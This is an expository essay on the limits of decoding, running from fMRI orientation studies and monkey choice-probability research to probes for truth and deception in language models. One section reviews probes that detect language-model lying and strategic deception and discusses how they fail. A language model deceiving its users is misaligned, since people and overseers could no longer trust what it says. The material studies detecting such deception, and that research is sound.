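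### Why fMRI reveals the orientation of stripes

V1 is a good place to check what a decoder detects, because electrode recordings show that its neurons respond to the orientation of lines. Neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* puts the width of a human column at 0.7 to 0.8 millimetres, while a typical voxel is about 2 millimetres on each side. A voxel should therefore contain similar numbers of neurons for every orientation, and respond about equally to vertical and horizontal stripes.

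In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used fMRI of the early visual areas to predict which of eight orientations a person was looking at on a single trial. When two sets of stripes overlapped and the person attended to one of them, the activity shifted towards the pattern for the attended orientation. Kamitani and Tong suggested that voxels unevenly sample the columns of neurons that respond to different orientations. One voxel might contain slightly more tissue that responds best to vertical lines, or its blood vessels might reflect activity in those columns more strongly. Each voxel would then be a very weak guide to orientation, but a decoder could combine hundreds of them. If this was right, fMRI could detect codes much finer than its resolution, and many researchers adopted decoding to look for such codes elsewhere in the brain.

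Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, proposed another explanation. They found that orientation preferences in V1 also form a coarse map that follows the layout of the visual field. Voxels that respond to places above or below the centre of gaze tend to prefer vertical lines, and voxels that respond to places on either side tend to prefer horizontal ones. The preferred lines point towards the centre of gaze, so researchers call this a radial bias. A decoder could use this bias without any information about columns, so Freeman and colleagues concluded that successful decoding does not necessarily reflect columns.

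Spirals seemed to offer a test of the two explanations. The lines in a clockwise spiral and its mirror image make the same angle with the direction of the centre but tilt opposite ways, so a radial bias alone would produce the same response to both. Decoders could tell them apart, which looked like evidence for the columns. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam reported in *Coarse-Scale Biases for Spirals and Orientation in Human Visual Cortex* (2013) that responses to spirals also have a coarse layout, because the radial bias is not the only large-scale preference in V1. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues reported in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (2013) that decoding still worked after they cut gratings and spirals into patches and swapped the patches between opposite orientations, so that the two images in a pair looked much alike overall.

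The next explanation concerned the images. Experimenters usually show stripes inside a ring, and where the stripes stop at its edges, the image contains extra detail whose form depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, ran such images through a computer model of V1 and added up the responses of simulated neurons of every orientation preference at each location. The sums showed the same radial bias that Freeman and colleagues had measured in people, even though adding up all the preferences should have made the sums the same for every orientation.

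The model also made a prediction that the other explanations did not. If the edges caused the bias, changing their direction while leaving the stripes alone should turn each voxel's preference by 90 degrees. Roth and colleagues varied the contrast of the stripes so that the edges ran either towards the centre of gaze or around it, and scanned people looking at both. The preferences turned as predicted. A decoder trained on one kind of edge and tested on the other scored below chance, so its errors were systematic. When Roth and colleagues shifted the orientation labels by 90 degrees, accuracy rose almost to the level of a decoder trained and tested on the same kind of edge.

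A decoder trained in the usual way on these images would have seemed to read the orientation of the stripes, but it would mostly have used the relation between the stripes and the edge. Roth and colleagues do not rule out other sources of orientation information. Their later paper, *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, used photographs of natural scenes and reports coarse orientation tuning even after allowing for the effect of edges. This supports a large-scale map, but not the earlier claim that ordinary fMRI reads columns.

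Throughout this dispute, everyone agreed that the decoders worked and that V1 represents orientation. That conclusion was true, but the decoders' success did not support it. Researchers could find this out in V1 because they had decades of electrode recordings to compare with, but they have no such check when they use decoding to explore a region nobody understands.

### Probes for truth in language models

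AI researchers have had a similar dispute about decoders for truth. A language model can produce a false statement even when it has the information to produce the true one, for instance because the prompt contains a common misconception. If the model's activations showed which statements it represents as true, an observer could detect when its output contradicts them.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried the direct approach in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They gave models true and false statements on several topics, trained a small neural network to classify the activations, and tested it on a topic that it had not seen. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Collin Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels, since people may not know the right answers to the questions that matter most. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models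 Without Supervision* (2022), they turned each question into a pair of texts, one answering yes and the other no. They then looked for a decoder that gave the two texts opposite scores, by minimising

[*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + min[*p*(yes), *p*(no)]²

where *p* is the decoder's probability that a text is true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second penalises a decoder that hedges by giving both texts a half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting decoders were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

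Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that decoders trained on ordinary statements did much worse on negated ones. This could happen if a decoder detected only whether a city and a country go together. It would correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Japan" as false, but it would get "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" wrong, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement without changing the city or the country. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that the problem is not limited to these decoders. In any set of statements that people can label, truth goes along with other properties, such as being widely believed, and a decoder could be tracking one of those.

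Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the label-free method does not favour truth over other properties. For any yes-or-no property, let *h* be 1 if a question has it and 0 if not. A decoder that sets *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h* makes both terms of the formula zero. To test this in practice, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then searched for a decoder that would distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. The method often found one that separated reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to find a decoder for Alice's opinion.

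Later work addressed some of these objections. Bürger and colleagues trained their decoder for Llama-3-8B on both ordinary and negated statements. They found one direction in the activations that separated true from false in both kinds, and another along which true and false switched sides when the statement contained a negation. A decoder trained only on ordinary statements would learn a mixture of the two directions, which explains why it fails on negated ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark addressed another confound, which is that a model often assigns higher probability to true sentences than to false ones. They included negated statements for which the true version tended to be less probable, and found that their decoders did not simply follow probability.

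Evaluations since 2025 have tested decoders on lies told in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear decoder on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the decoder caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests, but they still judged it inadequate as a defence. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues collected more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four models, varying the model's reason for lying and the subject of the lie. The detectors they tried, including a decoder of activations, consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the conversation alone.

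In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues changed only the wording of statements, such as by adding typing errors or rephrasing them. The separation between true and false statements shrank as the wording became less like the models' training text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a related weakness in decoders designed to detect misuse. Decoders that did well on short inputs often failed on long ones, and handling long inputs required a different design and more varied training data.

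These results make it unlikely that the better truth probes detect only one crude confound, such as the absence of "not", but they do not establish that a probe detects what a model believes. The labels in nearly all of these experiments record what is true in the world, and a decoder trained on them will track the truth as closely as the activations allow. Distinguishing belief from truth requires cases where the model is mistaken. If the probe marks a true statement as false, it may have detected the model's false belief or made an error, and both lower its accuracy score.

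### Controls for a successful decoder

The obvious control is to test the decoder on cases in which the variable and a rival would lead it to different answers, as was done to separate colour from shape among the hundred objects. Roth and colleagues did this by changing the boundaries, and Levinstein and Herrmann did it by adding negations. What the test shows depends on which recordings the researchers use to fit the decoder. If they fit it to the original recordings and test it on the new cases, they learn what that decoder was using. Refitting it to a balanced set shows whether the activity contains any information about the variable beyond what the rival provides. Both tests address only rivals that somebody has thought of, which can take years. Roth's experiment came thirteen years after Kamitani and Tong's.

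A decoder may also succeed because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the activity represents the property being decoded. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A decoder can be trained to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from a language model's activations. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of decoder to predict these labels. Random labels have no grammatical structure, so a decoder can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined a decoder's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

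A linear decoder and a small neural network applied to ELMo, a 2018 language model, both identified the part of speech about 97% of the time. On the random labels, the linear decoder reached about 71% and the neural network about 93%. Selectivity was therefore about 26 points for the linear decoder and only about 4 for the neural network. The neural network's success on parts of speech provides little information about ELMo, because a decoder with that much capacity could have learned nearly any labelling of the words.

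High selectivity does not show that the model uses the information. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy examined this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) with models that read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first. They built training sets in which a property such as verb tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Decoders could still recover the property from the trained models. Much of the information came from the ready-made numerical codes that the models were given for individual words. In further experiments with artificial data, the networks retained a property that varied at random and was unrelated to the right answer.

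### Random networks and dead salmon

Another kind of control runs the analysis on a system that cannot be processing the stimulus. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. Some voxels appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately omitted a standard correction for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 1,000 voxels and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50 voxels will pass even if none of them responds to the photographs.

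*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. In place of the salmon, it uses BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The model processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and its activations were averaged over each sentence. Several summary measures of these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance threshold and without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple decoder trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

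The correlations would probably disappear with the standard correction, but the decoder succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. Sentences that contain "awful" still produce different activations from sentences that contain "superb". A decoder trained on labelled reviews can learn this difference, in effect using the activations as a scrambled copy of the review.

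*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular sample, the random starting point or a missing statistical correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as when a researcher allows only linear decoders and the information is not in linear form.
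- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** The researcher measures whether a decoder can find a concept, and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT suffers from the first and the last. To guard against such results, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network as well as on the trained one. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained network, then

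*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

estimates how often a network without the learned mechanism would do so well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01, and if four of them match the trained network it is just under 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three well-known kinds of result. For sentiment, decoders on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from decoders on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third experiment used a small model called Pythia-160m to decode the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Its random networks kept the trained codes for individual words and had random weights only in the layers above. The codes alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of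 the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better in the last layers.

On 1,000 sentences, this decoder provided no evidence that training had given BERT information about sentiment, but that doesn't show that BERT lacks it. The place-name experiment is more informative because it left the word codes intact. This made it possible to separate what the later layers contribute from what the names already convey, and most of the geographic information was in the names.

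A network that passes the test has learned something that makes the variable easier to decode. But the network may not use that information, as in Ravichander's experiments, and the decoder may be detecting a confound that the network also learned. For example, a trained model has surely learned to distinguish widely held beliefs from obscure ones, so a decoder for popularity would pass as easily as one for truth. The test also doesn't help when incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents as the deeper problem.

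### When a decoder finds nothing

A failure to decode information, like a success, shows less than it seems to. The visual cortex of macaque monkeys contains patches in which neurons respond strongly to faces. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (2015), Dubois, de Berker and Tsao compared what decoders could extract from individual neurons and from fMRI in these patches. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the monkeys saw five men's faces from five angles. Four monkeys had electrodes and five had scans, but only one had both.

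Both the neuron recordings and the fMRI scans revealed the angle of the face. The neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain also carried a great deal of information about whose face it was, but the decoder could not recover any of this from the scans. In one patch, the neurons conveyed both angle and identity, but fMRI picked up only the angle. Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that respond most to the same angle tend to sit close together, so a voxel's overall signal can vary with angle, whereas neurons that respond most to the same person are scattered, so their signals average out.

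A researcher with only the scans might have concluded that these patches represent the angle of a face but not whose face it is. In artificial networks, every activation is available, so this kind of averaging need not occur. But a linear decoder can still miss information that no weighted sum can extract. Suppose two units are each either on or off, and the variable is whether they match. Each unit is on half the time whether or not they match, so no linear decoder can decode the variable perfectly, although a later layer could easily compare the two units.

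### From decoding to behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues want neuroscientists to keep using decoding. The dictum fails because the observer's decoder is a poor substitute for the brain's own readout, so they look for evidence that depends on that readout, and behaviour is the obvious candidate. But they don't think predicting behaviour is enough. For instance, V1 activity can predict whether someone will experience a visual illusion, although other areas may have to transform the information before it can affect what the person reports.

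They propose that the structure of the activity should predict behaviour by way of a psychological model. In one such model, people decide quickly when the evidence is far from the boundary between two categories and slowly when it is close. A linear decoder also has a boundary, and every pattern of activity lies at some distance from it. In two studies of how people categorise objects, Carlson, Ritchie and their co-authors found that people responded faster to objects whose activity lay further from the decoder's boundary. In another approach, Sha and colleagues asked people how alike various animals and objects were, then looked for brain regions where the patterns of activity were alike in the same way. The best match was a gradual scale from inanimate to animate, not a sharp division.

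Predicting reaction times is a harder test for a decoder than accuracy. A decoder that relied on the edges of an image would be unlikely to predict how long people take to judge the stripes. Ritchie and colleagues present these studies as a way forward, but don't claim that they settle what any region represents. Reaction times depend on the activity that the brain reads out, but a copy of that activity that the brain didn't use would have the same distances and similarities, and would pass the test equally well.

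## Evidence from activity that predicts choices

Decoding a stimulus from brain activity does not show that the animal uses that activity. If a neuron's activity varies while the stimulus stays the same, and the animal's choices vary with it, this suggests that the neuron helps produce those choices, but the neuron could also predict them because it shares noise with other neurons, because the decision affects its activity, or because its activity and the choices both happen to change slowly over an hour.

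### Correct and incorrect trials

In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance* (2007), Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people as they judged which category a shape belonged to, then compared correct and incorrect trials. If the brain uses a pattern of activity for this judgement, a decoder should find more information about the category in that pattern on correct trials.

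According to Ritchie and colleagues' summary of the results, the early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects, both contained information about the category. A decoder could recover the category from the lateral occipital cortex on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. In the early areas, the strength of the pattern did not depend on whether the person was right. This suggests that only the lateral occipital patterns drive the answers.

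The comparison distinguishes between two regions that decoding alone would have treated alike. But a lapse of attention could weaken the lateral occipital pattern and separately cause the person to guess. The result for the early areas also doesn't rule out that the brain used them. Most of what the lateral occipital cortex receives from the eyes comes through those areas, so the person could hardly have done the task without them. If the errors arose at a later stage, the early patterns would look the same on correct and incorrect trials.

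Even when activity matches behaviour very closely, other brain areas might still have to transform the information before it can affect what people do. Ritchie and colleagues illustrated this objection with V1 and a visual illusion. It also applies to the work of Philiastides and Sajda, who found no significant difference between people's performance curves and those of a decoder trained on electrical recordings from their scalps.

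### Choice probability

Comparing correct with incorrect trials mixes the effect of the stimulus with the effect of the choice. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) separated the two effects in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*. They recorded single neurons in MT, the motion area, while monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together, either in the direction the neuron responded to most or in the opposite direction, and the rest moved at random. The monkey then reported which direction it had seen by looking at one of two targets. On some trials all the dots moved at random, so there was no right answer, but the monkey still had to choose.

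Choice probability measures how well one neuron predicts a monkey's choices when the stimulus is held fixed. It is the probability that the neuron fired more on a randomly picked trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a randomly picked trial where it chose the other direction. Suppose the neuron fired 12, 9 and 14 pulses on three trials with the preferred choice, and 8, 10 and 7 on three trials with the other. The preferred choice has the higher count in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 8/9, or about 0.89. A neuron unrelated to the choice has a choice probability of 0.5.

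In MT the average choice probability was about 0.55, which is a weak relationship but a surprisingly strong one if the brain averages many neurons. If 100 neurons contribute equally and their noise is independent, each has a choice probability of about 0.545. With 10,000 neurons this falls to about 0.505, which no ordinary experiment could distinguish from chance. Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, simulated a decision that pools the responses of many MT neurons. Simulations of this kind showed that neurons in a large pool have noticeable choice probabilities only if they share some of their noise. Averaging does not remove the shared noise, so it affects the decision, and every neuron that shares it then predicts the choice.

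### Neurons that predict choices without affecting them

The exact relationship comes from Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*. In their model, the brain multiplies each neuron's response by a readout weight, adds up the results and makes one choice if the total exceeds a threshold. Let *b* be the list of readout weights and *C* the table of noise covariances, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the shared noise of each pair elsewhere. The correlation between neuron *k* and the brain's total, called its choice correlation, is

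*r*ₖ = (*Cb*)ₖ / √(*C*ₖₖ · *b*′*Cb*)

The numerator adds up neuron *k*'s covariance with every neuron, including itself, each multiplied by that neuron's weight. The quantity *b*′*Cb* is the variance of the total. If the noise is Gaussian and the animal makes the two choices equally often, the choice probability is

CPₖ = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan(*r*ₖ / √(2 − *r*ₖ²))

For weak correlations this is close to 1/2 + 0.45*r*ₖ. Neuron *k*'s own weight is only one of the terms in the numerator, so its choice probability can be high when that weight is zero. Two neurons, each with a variance of 1, are enough to show this:

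| Weights of neurons 1 and 2 | Noise correlation | Choice probability of neuron 1 | Choice probability of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the brain ignores neuron 2. The covariances with the total are 1 and 0.5, and the variance of the total is 1, so neuron 2 has a choice correlation of 0.5 and a choice probability of 0.73, far above what Britten and colleagues typically found in MT. In the last row, the brain subtracts half of neuron 2's response, which removes some of the noise in neuron 1. The subtraction exactly cancels the effect of neuron 2's correlation with neuron 1, so its choice correlation is zero. An observer would make the opposite mistake and conclude that neuron 2 is unrelated to the choice, although changing its activity would change the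 decision.

In a large population, a neuron's own contribution to the decision barely affects its choice probability. Suppose that the brain averages 1,000 neurons and that every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. Each of these neurons has a choice probability of 0.644. A neuron that the brain ignores, but that has the same correlation with each of the 1,000, has a choice probability of 0.643. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) gives an approximate standard error for measured choice probabilities, which is about 0.06 for 100 trials split evenly between the choices. An experimenter would need nearly 200,000 trials to reduce the standard error to the size of the difference between these two choice probabilities.

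Researchers hoped that the pattern of choice probabilities across many neurons might show more than a single value does. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2014) examined this in MSTd, a brain area that responds to the direction in which a monkey is moving. Some MSTd neurons prefer one direction when the monkey has only visual cues and the opposite direction when it has only its sense of balance. These "opposite" cells had choice probabilities above 0.5 when the monkey judged its direction by balance, but below 0.5 when it judged by sight. When it judged by sight, therefore, the cells fired more if the monkey chose the direction they did not prefer.

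Gu and colleagues twice simulated 1,000 neurons, half of them opposite cells. In one simulation, the opposite cells did not contribute to the decision but shared noise with cells that did. In the other, they shared no effective noise with those cells but contributed to the decision according to the direction they preferred when motion was sensed by balance. Both simulations reproduced the odd pattern of choice probabilities. Gu and colleagues favour the second explanation because it agreed better with the noise correlations they had measured and with the monkeys' performance. The choice probabilities alone did not show whether the opposite cells contributed to the decision.

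Haefner (2015), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, shows that choice probabilities move away from 0.5 when the animal favours one answer. If the animal gives the same answer on 90% of trials, a neuron whose choice probability would otherwise be 0.60 has one of about 0.62, with the same weights and noise. In a comparison between experiments, a brain area could therefore seem more closely tied to decisions only because researchers tested it with easier stimuli.

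### Recovering the readout weights

The formula can also be used in reverse. An observer who knows the noise covariances and each neuron's covariance with the decision can recover the weights by multiplying the latter by the inverse of *C*. In the second row of the table, the covariances with the decision are 1 and 0.5, and the calculation is

weight of neuron 1 = (4/3)(1) − (2/3)(0.5) = 1

weight of neuron 2 = −(2/3)(1) + (4/3)(0.5) = 0

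The observer correctly concludes that the brain ignores neuron 2. In practice, the variance of the brain's total is unknown, so choice correlations give the weights only up to a common factor, but they still show which weights are zero.

The inferred weights are sensitive to errors in the noise correlation. If the observer measured it as 0.4 instead of 0.5, neuron 2 would seem to have one eighth of the weight of neuron 1. If they measured 0.6, neuron 2 would seem to have a negative weight, about one seventh the size of neuron 1's. If they had not recorded neuron 1 at all, they would have no reason to suspect that neuron 2's relationship with the choice came from its correlation with another neuron.

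For a real population, the observer would have to simultaneously record all the neurons that affect the decision, over many repetitions of the same stimulus. A thousand neurons have 499,500 pairs, each with its own covariance. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, point out that the number of covariances grows faster than the number of measurements as the population gets larger. The relevant neurons may also lie in several areas, some where the shape of the brain makes large recordings nearly impossible.

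Cortical neurons inherit noise from the smaller number of neurons that supply their input. Part of this noise looks exactly like a change in the stimulus, so adding more cortical neurons cannot average it away. This part limits what the whole population can convey, but it is especially hard to detect because it may contribute very little to the correlation between any two neurons. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tried to avoid measuring every covariance by comparing two simple models of the noise and adding the results of silencing experiments. They applied this method to MSTd and to VIP, a parietal area whose activity predicts the monkey's judgements better than MSTd's does, even though the monkey can make those judgements without it. The existing data fitted both models, although the brain gives VIP too much weight under one and too little under the other.

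Estimating how many neurons a decision uses, and over what period it adds up their pulses, takes less data than finding the weight of each neuron. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, present a method for estimating these two quantities. It works on simulated data if the observer records at least as many neurons as the decision uses. With fewer, it needs extra assumptions about the unrecorded neurons.

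Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, use a test that requires only one neuron at a time. If the brain combines the responses in the best possible linear way, each neuron's choice correlation should equal

*r*ₖ = *d*′ₖ / *d*′

where *d*′ₖ measures how well neuron *k* distinguishes two stimuli and *d*′ measures how well the animal does. More informative neurons should therefore predict choices better. Yang and colleagues extended the test to non-linear combinations of responses. They applied it to V1 recordings from monkeys that saw oriented stimuli and had to judge which statistical distribution each one came from. The results were consistent with nearly optimal decoding.

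A neuron can pass this test even if the brain ignores it. Suppose that in the two-neuron example a change in the stimulus shifts neuron 1's activity by one standard deviation and neuron 2's by half of one. Neuron 2 then adds no information to neuron 1's, and the best readout gives it no weight. Neuron 2's choice correlation is still 0.5, as the test predicts. The test shows whether the brain uses the available information efficiently, but not which neurons that information comes from.

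In the example of the hundred objects, an observer cannot use any of these methods to determine whether a readout uses unit A, unit B or both. B is a perfect copy of A, so their correlation is 1 and *C* has no inverse. A readout that uses only A, only B or half of each predicts the same recordings, however many trials the observer collects.

### Signals that come back from the decision

Sensory neurons can influence a choice, but areas involved in decisions also send signals back to sensory areas. A sensory neuron's activity might therefore predict the choice because the choice, or a leaning towards it, has already affected the neuron.

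Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming found evidence that a neuron's activity can predict a choice for reasons other than its effect on that choice, in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect* (2009). They recorded neurons in V2, a visual area next to V1, while monkeys judged whether a patch of dots lay in front of its surroundings or behind them. The depth of the dots changed at random many times a second, and by comparing these changes with the monkeys' answers, they could estimate how much each part of the trial had influenced the choice. The influence was greatest early in the trial and then declined. If choice probabilities arose only because the neurons affected the decision, they should have declined too, but they stayed high to the end of the trial.

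Slow noise could explain some of this without any feedback, because a neuron that was unusually active early in the trial, when its activity could affect the choice, might still be unusually active later. In *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities in cortical area MT*, Klaus Wimmer and colleagues (2015) therefore examined the time course of choice probability, using a model in which sensory neurons and decision neurons excite each other. In the model, the sensory neurons' effect on the decision produces a component of choice probability that rises early and then fades, while the decision's effect on the sensory neurons produces a component that grows later in the trial. Recordings from MT showed both components.

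In *Feedback determines the structure of correlated variability in primary visual cortex* (2018), Adrian Bondy, Ralf Haefner and Bruce Cumming instead changed the judgement that monkeys made about the same set of images. The noise correlations among V1 neurons changed systematically with the judgement, which noise from the eyes could not explain. The decision process therefore partly produces the covariances that an observer would need to recover the readout, even in the first visual area of the cortex.

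Feedback can make the recovered weights badly wrong. Suppose the decision depends on the sum of neuron 1's activity and an equal amount of independent noise from unrecorded neurons. Neuron 2 has no effect on the decision, but it receives a copy of that sum and adds its own noise, with a variance of 1. Neuron 1 then has a choice probability of 0.83 and neuron 2 has one of 0.89, so the neuron that only receives the decision predicts it better. Even without measurement error, multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives the two neurons equal weights.

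Chicharro and colleagues show that the formula linking choice correlation to choice probability holds whether the neurons influence the choice or the choice influences the neurons. Only inferring weights from choice correlations requires the assumption that the neurons influence the choice. Restricting the analysis to the start of a trial helps to exclude the effects of a decision the animal has already made. However, the animal may have expected one answer before the stimulus appeared, and this expectation could affect both the sensory neurons and the choice.

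### Slow drift and nonsense correlations

Shared noise and feedback produce real correlations that observers can misinterpret, but other published correlations may not be real. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule asked why unrelated quantities that change gradually over time so often seem related. He called such results nonsense correlations. Between 1866 and 1911, for example, the death rate in England and Wales and the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England both fell, with a correlation of 0.95.

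In many brain recordings, both the neuron's activity and the animal's behaviour can change slowly. Over an hour, an electrode may shift slightly, the animal becomes tired and less thirsty, and its preference for one response may drift. Neighbouring trials then largely repeat each other, but a standard significance test treats every trial as a separate piece of evidence.

Suppose that a neuron's activity and a measure of behaviour are unrelated, but that on every trial each keeps nine tenths of its previous distance from its average and adds new random noise. The variance of the correlation between them is about 9.5 times what the standard test assumes. In a long session, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 52% of the time. Collecting more trials doesn't help, because the threshold for significance shrinks at the same rate as the chance correlations.

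Guido Meijer demonstrated the problem in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (2021). Meijer compared recordings from mice with cryptocurrency prices, and many of the neurons passed a standard test for correlation. Nobody would take this as evidence that the neurons represent those prices, but the same analysis with a more plausible variable would have looked like a discovery.

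Shuffling the order of the trials, a common way to check a correlation, does not rule out a nonsense correlation, one produced by drift in both series. Shuffling destroys the drift along with any real relationship, so the correlation is compared with data that could not have produced a nonsense correlation. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020), Kenneth Harris compared several alternatives on simulated data. The best ones keep the drift in both series and break only the connection between the two.

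If the experimenter generated a variable at random, an analyst can draw thousands of new sequences by the same rule and check whether the neuron's activity correlates better with the real sequence than with the new ones. For the brain-wide recordings by Meshulam and colleagues, for instance, each new sequence would put the pattern mostly on one side of the screen for a block of trials and then mostly on the other. Harris calls these new sequences pseudosessions. They serve as a null model because the neuron cannot have responded to sequences that were never presented.

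Because the animal makes its own choices, the experimenter cannot redraw them in this way. The analyst can instead compare each neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions recorded under the same conditions. By chance, a neuron's activity would correlate more strongly with behaviour from its own session than with behaviour from any of 19 others 1 time in 20. With only a few sessions, this test cannot give convincing significance for a single neuron, but the analyst can still use it to combine evidence from many neurons.

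With only one session, the analyst can shift one series against the other and discard the trials at the ends that no longer overlap. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), Harris proves a limit on the false positives for this method. Suppose that the analyst tries every shift up to *N* trials in either direction. If the two series are unrelated, and the one being shifted has stable statistical properties over time, the unshifted correlation will be among the *m* highest with a probability of at most

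*m* / (*N* + 1)

With shifts of up to 99 trials in either direction, the true alignment must rank among the top five of 199 for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. Moving the trials that fall off the end back to the beginning would keep every trial, but it creates a sudden jump that a drifting series does not contain, so the limit no longer applies.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

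Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein argued in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018) that slow drift had undermined a well-known finding. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps animals learn which actions bring rewards. Researchers had reported that some of its neurons represent action values, meaning how much reward the animal expects from a particular action, such as turning left. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. The researchers estimate the value *Q* of an action from the animal's history, with a rule such as

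new *Q* = old *Q* + α(reward − old *Q*)

where α sets how fast the animal learns. If α is 0.1, each update keeps nine tenths of the old value, so the estimate drifts slowly by design. The researchers then test whether a neuron's activity varies with the value of each action. They classify it as an action-value neuron if it varies significantly with one value but not the other.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this procedure to neurons that could not represent the values. Some were simulated neurons whose activity wandered at random, and others came from unrelated experiments, including recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. The procedure identified many action-value neurons in both groups. They also reanalysed recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, with a test that compared neurons with the values from other sessions, and they no longer detected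 action values.

The other objection would apply even without drift. An animal could learn which action to prefer without ever estimating what each is worth. A neuron that represents this preference would fire more as the value of one action rises and less as the value of the other rises. Its activity should therefore vary with both values, but because the recordings are noisy, a test can miss one of these effects. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting each effect independently, it will detect exactly one in half of these neurons and wrongly classify those neurons as action-value neurons.

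Eun Ju Shin and colleagues, some of whom had reported the original findings, replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021). They reanalysed recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus using several tests designed to allow for slow drift. They accepted that earlier studies might have overestimated the number of action-value neurons, but found that drift could not fully explain the signals in their data. They also found that activity related to action values was mixed with activity related to other aspects of the decision.

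The reply makes it hard to argue that every reported action-value signal was a statistical accident. It answers the objection about preferences less well, because we would expect a mixture of signals if the brain represented several related quantities, and a neuron's place in that mixture depends on which quantities the researcher includes. The original failure to find action values is not strong evidence that there are none, because a test that properly allows for drift has fewer independent trials and can miss a real signal. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded only that the claim needed new evidence. They suggested experiments in which the animal has already learned the values and the order of trials is random, so that the values jump from trial to trial and a neuron whose activity drifts could not follow them by accident.

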